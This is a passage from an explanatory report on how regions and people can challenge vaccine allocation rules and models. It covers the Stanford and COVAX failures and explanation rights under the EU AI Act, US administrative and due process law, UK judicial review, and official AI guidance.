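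### What reading the rule could prevent

Published population rules probably prevented some kinds of abuse. A government that wanted to favour a political ally would have had to change a census figure or depart from the formula, and anyone with the allocations and the population data could have detected either. The complaints the *New York Times* reported about the federal rule concerned data, timing and missing deliveries, not favouritism. This is weak evidence that the rule prevented favouritism, because nobody can observe the favours a different rule would have allowed.

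The failures in the three cases needed other remedies as well:

| Failure | Could a reader of the rule have seen it? | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A US survey might undercount some groups | Yes | Local counts and a way to submit them |
| States could not explain changes in their weekly doses | No | Publishing the supply estimate and every allocation |
| COVAX ignored vaccine from other sources | Yes, but not how much it would matter | A simulation, and countries without other suppliers at the table |
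| Stanford's residents had no location | Only someone who knew how residents work | Residents at the table |
| Almost no residents were in the first 5,000 | No | A trial run on the staff list |
| Stanford's leaders reportedly left a known error in place | No | An appeal that someone had to answer before vaccination began |

A trial run is the easiest of these remedies, and it would have revealed the most obvious failure. But it only produces a list of who gets what, and someone still has to recognise that the list is wrong. A Stanford administrator might have seen nothing wrong with "seven residents", but any resident would have objected at once. Officials running a trial should therefore show the results to the people affected, as Beam's email would have done.

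COVAX's independent group shows how checking allocations against a rule differs from hearing appeals. Its members could question the taskforce's proposals and ask for adjustments. Their published functions included making sure that each proposal used the latest data, but not hearing complaints from countries. In its first months, the group validated allocations by consensus under a rule that ignored most other supplies.

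At Stanford, complaints changed the plan only after residents had gathered outside the hospital and journalists had started writing about them. If the chief residents' account is right, leaders had from Tuesday to Friday to correct the list. Someone with the authority to hear appeals could have heard one before the first injection.

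## What law and official guidance require

A court or regulator can sometimes force an authority to explain or reconsider an allocation. But the rights that refer specifically to AI mostly belong to individuals, such as a patient whose home care an agency has cut. A ministry that divides vaccine between regions makes no decision about any named person, so South's 140,000 older residents may have weaker rights to an explanation than that patient has.

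### Whether a regional share counts as a decision about a person

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

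South's difficulty is that the relevant entry in Annex III, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether natural persons are eligible for essential services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies or public bodies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give many examples for this entry, such as unemployment benefit and social housing, but none involves dividing supplies between regions.

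A resident of South could still point to the Commission's example of a local authority using a system to ration scarce home-care hours among eligible people. The Commission treats that system as high-risk because it affects people's access to care, and a plan that sends South no doses also determines whether a resident can get one. A system that informs decisions about places can also be high-risk under a separate entry for emergency services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that recommends where to send staff to contain a wildfire, which is high-risk partly because it helps direct resources to particular locations.

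The ministry could answer that a home-care system compares individuals, while its optimiser uses only regional totals, and that the wildfire example concerns emergency responders. The draft guidelines also exclude systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement, because companies are not natural persons. South's health department is not a natural person either. The ministry probably has the better argument, but the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

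Even if point 5(a) did cover regional shares, the ministry might claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The Commission exempts a system that helps to position firefighters before a likely emergency, if analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. But it does not exempt a system that recommends whether to pay someone unemployment benefit, even though a case handler makes the decision. An optimiser that gives an official finished regional shares to approve looks more like the benefits system.

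The focus on individuals can produce odd results. Suppose South receives 20,000 doses, and its clinics use a machine-learned risk score to decide who goes first. A resident ranked 30,000th could probably ask for an explanation of her ranking under Article 86. But the clinics would not have to explain why South received 20,000 doses instead of its pro rata share of 50,000, which would have been enough to include her.

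The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, so it does not cover pro rata allocation. If South lost doses because of a neural network's recommendation, someone could have a right under the Act, but no one would if a simple formula led to the same loss.

EU data protection law contains a similar right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that supplying a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, stating how far different data would have changed the result. But this right covers decisions based on a person's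 own data, and a regional forecast may contain no personal data. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with data protection law and applies only to high-risk systems.

### What the Act requires of the ministry

Other parts of the Act concern what officials must understand. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developers' instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". The Act so does not require the readable models that Rudin recommends, and a ministry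 could meet Article 13 with a random forest.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The experiment with clinicians and a biased model suggests this will be hard.

*Article 27*, also in the European Commission's text, comes closest to covering a losing region. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and the arrangements for complaints. A ministry could name "older residents of regions with low forecasts" as an affected group. But the ministry reports the results to the national regulator, and Article 27 gives the group no right to see or answer them. Under Article 85, any person or organisation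 can complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act. South's health department could complain if the ministry had skipped the assessment, but only if the system was high-risk.

### When the EU rules start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendments became law through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the start date is now 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, reports that the standards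 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026.

The delay also seems to suspend the right to an explanation in Article 86, although that article was not itself postponed. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones Articles 13, 14 and 27 and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A patient could argue that the right already exists, because Annex III lists the systems it covers. An authority could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, and this reading seems stronger because Annex III takes effect through that rule.

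A ministry that introduces a system before December 2027 may have even longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line with the Act. The Commission's guidelines could also change. The Commission opened a consultation on them on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

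For now, an EU ministry's duty to explain regional shares depends mainly on its own country's administrative law.

### How American courts review an agency's reasons

In the United States, the main duty to explain applies to federal agencies' decisions, whatever technology the agencies use. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people, organisations and states harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. An agency can lose for ignoring an important part of the problem, even if its conclusion was defensible.

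This duty still applies when an agency uses a model. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), a federal appeals court threw out parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the agency had relied on a model of crash risk without letting the public comment on its method or explaining important parts of it.

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and disregard reasons its lawyers think of later. If an agency adds an explanation only after someone sues, a court might therefore disregard it. Recording the explanation before an official signs the allocation would be safer.

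A state that objected to the pro rata vaccine rule could have argued that the health department never explained why it decided against counting cases, but a court might have declined to consider the argument. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a programme for disabled children in the Southwest so that it could use the resources for a national programme. The Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not review this choice under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress had given the Service a lump sum and left it to decide how to spend the money. A state that wanted more doses could face the same obstacle if Congress had funded the doses this way and set no rule for dividing them.

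### Two Medicaid formulas

Courts have gone further for individuals whose care was cut using a formula. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. People who qualify are legally entitled to its benefits, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a state to give them adequate notice and a fair chance to object before cutting their care.

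In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho's health department after a formula reduced their care budgets. The department did not adequately explain the reductions in its notices and at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal trial court blocked the cuts, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the formula, they found that its developers had discarded about two thirds of the available records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the trial court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. In a later settlement covering about 4,000 people, the state agreed to develop a new method.

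*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) concerned home care for people with serious disabilities. Nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. The state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into categories by their answers to a long questionnaire, and many people lost hours of care. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. In 2018 a trial judge made the order permanent. The dispute also revealed a coding error involving cerebral palsy that had given hundreds of people wrong results, mostly reducing their hours.

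Idaho lost because it could not show that its budgets were based on sound data, and Arkansas lost because it had adopted its method without proper notice. Neither court required a simpler formula, and neither formula was a neural network. Disclosure still mattered a great deal in Idaho, because the experts could not have found the discarded records without it.

These cases would help South less than they seem to, because a resident who has never been promised a dose has nothing comparable to a Medicaid entitlement. Also, the courts in these cases could order the states to restore earlier budgets or hours, but no court could give South more doses without taking them from another region.

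Due process also gives little protection against decisions that affect a whole area alike. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all Denver property by 40 per cent. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no constitutional right to individual hearings, because it was impractical to give so many people a direct say in the decision. They had to rely on the political process. South's residents could do the same, but they would be outvoted if North and East both preferred the existing plan.

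### Reasons and working models in Britain

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but a statute may impose one, and courts can require reasons when fairness demands them. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the home secretary had to tell life prisoners why they had received their minimum terms. Anyone with a sufficient interest in a decision can seek judicial review, usually within three months. If the claim succeeds, the court can quash the decision and send it back.

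The most useful precedent for allocation models is *Eisai v. NICE* (2008). NICE had used a spreadsheet model to help decide whether the National Health Service should cover drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and gave the drugs' manufacturers a version they could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because they needed a working copy to test how different assumptions would change the result.

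A region has the same need. If South's director could read the ministry's formula but not run it, the director might never find the point at which East's doses would move to South. *Eisai* concerned participants in a formal consultation, so it does not guarantee regions a working copy, but South could cite it if the ministry had consulted the regions about its model.

British regions can also challenge the shares themselves, although courts are reluctant to interfere. In *Rotherham* (2015), local councils from Merseyside and South Yorkshire argued that the government had unfairly divided European development money between regions. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by four to three, and the majority gave ministers wide discretion over how to share limited funds.

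### Official rules and guidance on AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for the US government's own use of AI. Its "high-impact" category includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health, or an individual's or organisation's access to important government services. This definition fits regional allocation better than the EU's because it covers organisations' access to services, and a state or county health department is an organisation.

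Agencies had a year to adopt the memorandum's minimum practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight, and consultation with users and the public. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply, unless they obtain a waiver. The requirement to offer human review and a chance to appeal refers to affected individuals, so a state might have no appeal even if the agency counted it as affected when classifying the system. The memorandum does not bind state governments or give anyone a new right to sue.

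Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools. Since February 2024 the government has required its departments to use it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A record covers what a tool does, why the department uses it, what data it uses, how people oversee it and how someone can appeal. Anyone can read the records, so South would not have to show that it was an affected person. But a record describes the tool in general, so it would not explain a particular week's shares. The requirement is government policy, not law, and departments are not fined for failing to publish.

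WHO's 2021 *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* is broader. Its six principles include transparency and explainability, and it recommends tailoring explanations to their recipients. It also says that groups, as well as individuals, should be able to question decisions based on algorithms and obtain redress. This covers South more clearly than any of the binding rules does, but the guidance is voluntary.

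### What a losing region could demand

The table gives the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can get | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force, but probably unusable until December 2027 | Complaint to the regulator, or a claim under national law |
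| US Administrative Procedure Act | People and organisations harmed by a federal decision, including states | Review of the agency's reasons and evidence | After a final decision | The court sets the decision aside |
| US due process | A person with a legal entitlement | Notice, reasons and a chance to object | Usually before the loss | The court blocks the cut |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Individuals affected by high-impact AI | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Since April 2026 | Within the agency only |
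| UK judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest, including councils | Reasons, if fairness or a statute requires them | Usually within three months of the decision | The court quashes the decision |
| UK transparency standard | Anyone | A published description of the tool | Since February 2024 | None in the standard |
| WHO guidance | Individuals and groups | Explanation, questioning and redress | Since 2021 | None |

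South's health department could probably go to court in Britain, and in the United States if it could overcome *Lincoln v. Vigil*. In either country, the court would consider whether the ministry had acted rationally, fairly and within its powers, not whether South should have had a minimum share. The ministry might well win if it had clearly recorded why it chose to maximise deaths averted, even though South received nothing.

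South's residents are in a weaker position. Few could afford a court case, and no individual right clearly covers the region's share. Freedom of information laws might give them the formula or the data, but these laws generally cover only records that an authority already holds. If nobody wrote down why the ministry had rejected a floor, a request would not reveal the reason.

Time is a problem for both. A court can suspend a decision quickly, but suspending a vaccine allocation could keep doses in a warehouse while people die, so judges would have good reason to refuse. If the case took six months, South might win the right to a new decision only after people elsewhere had received the doses.

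A country that loses doses in an international scheme has even fewer options, because these national and EU rules were not written for countries in that position. If a model had calculated Zambia's smaller second delivery from COVAX, Zambia could have cited the WHO guidance when asking why, but it could not have sued COVAX for ignoring that guidance.
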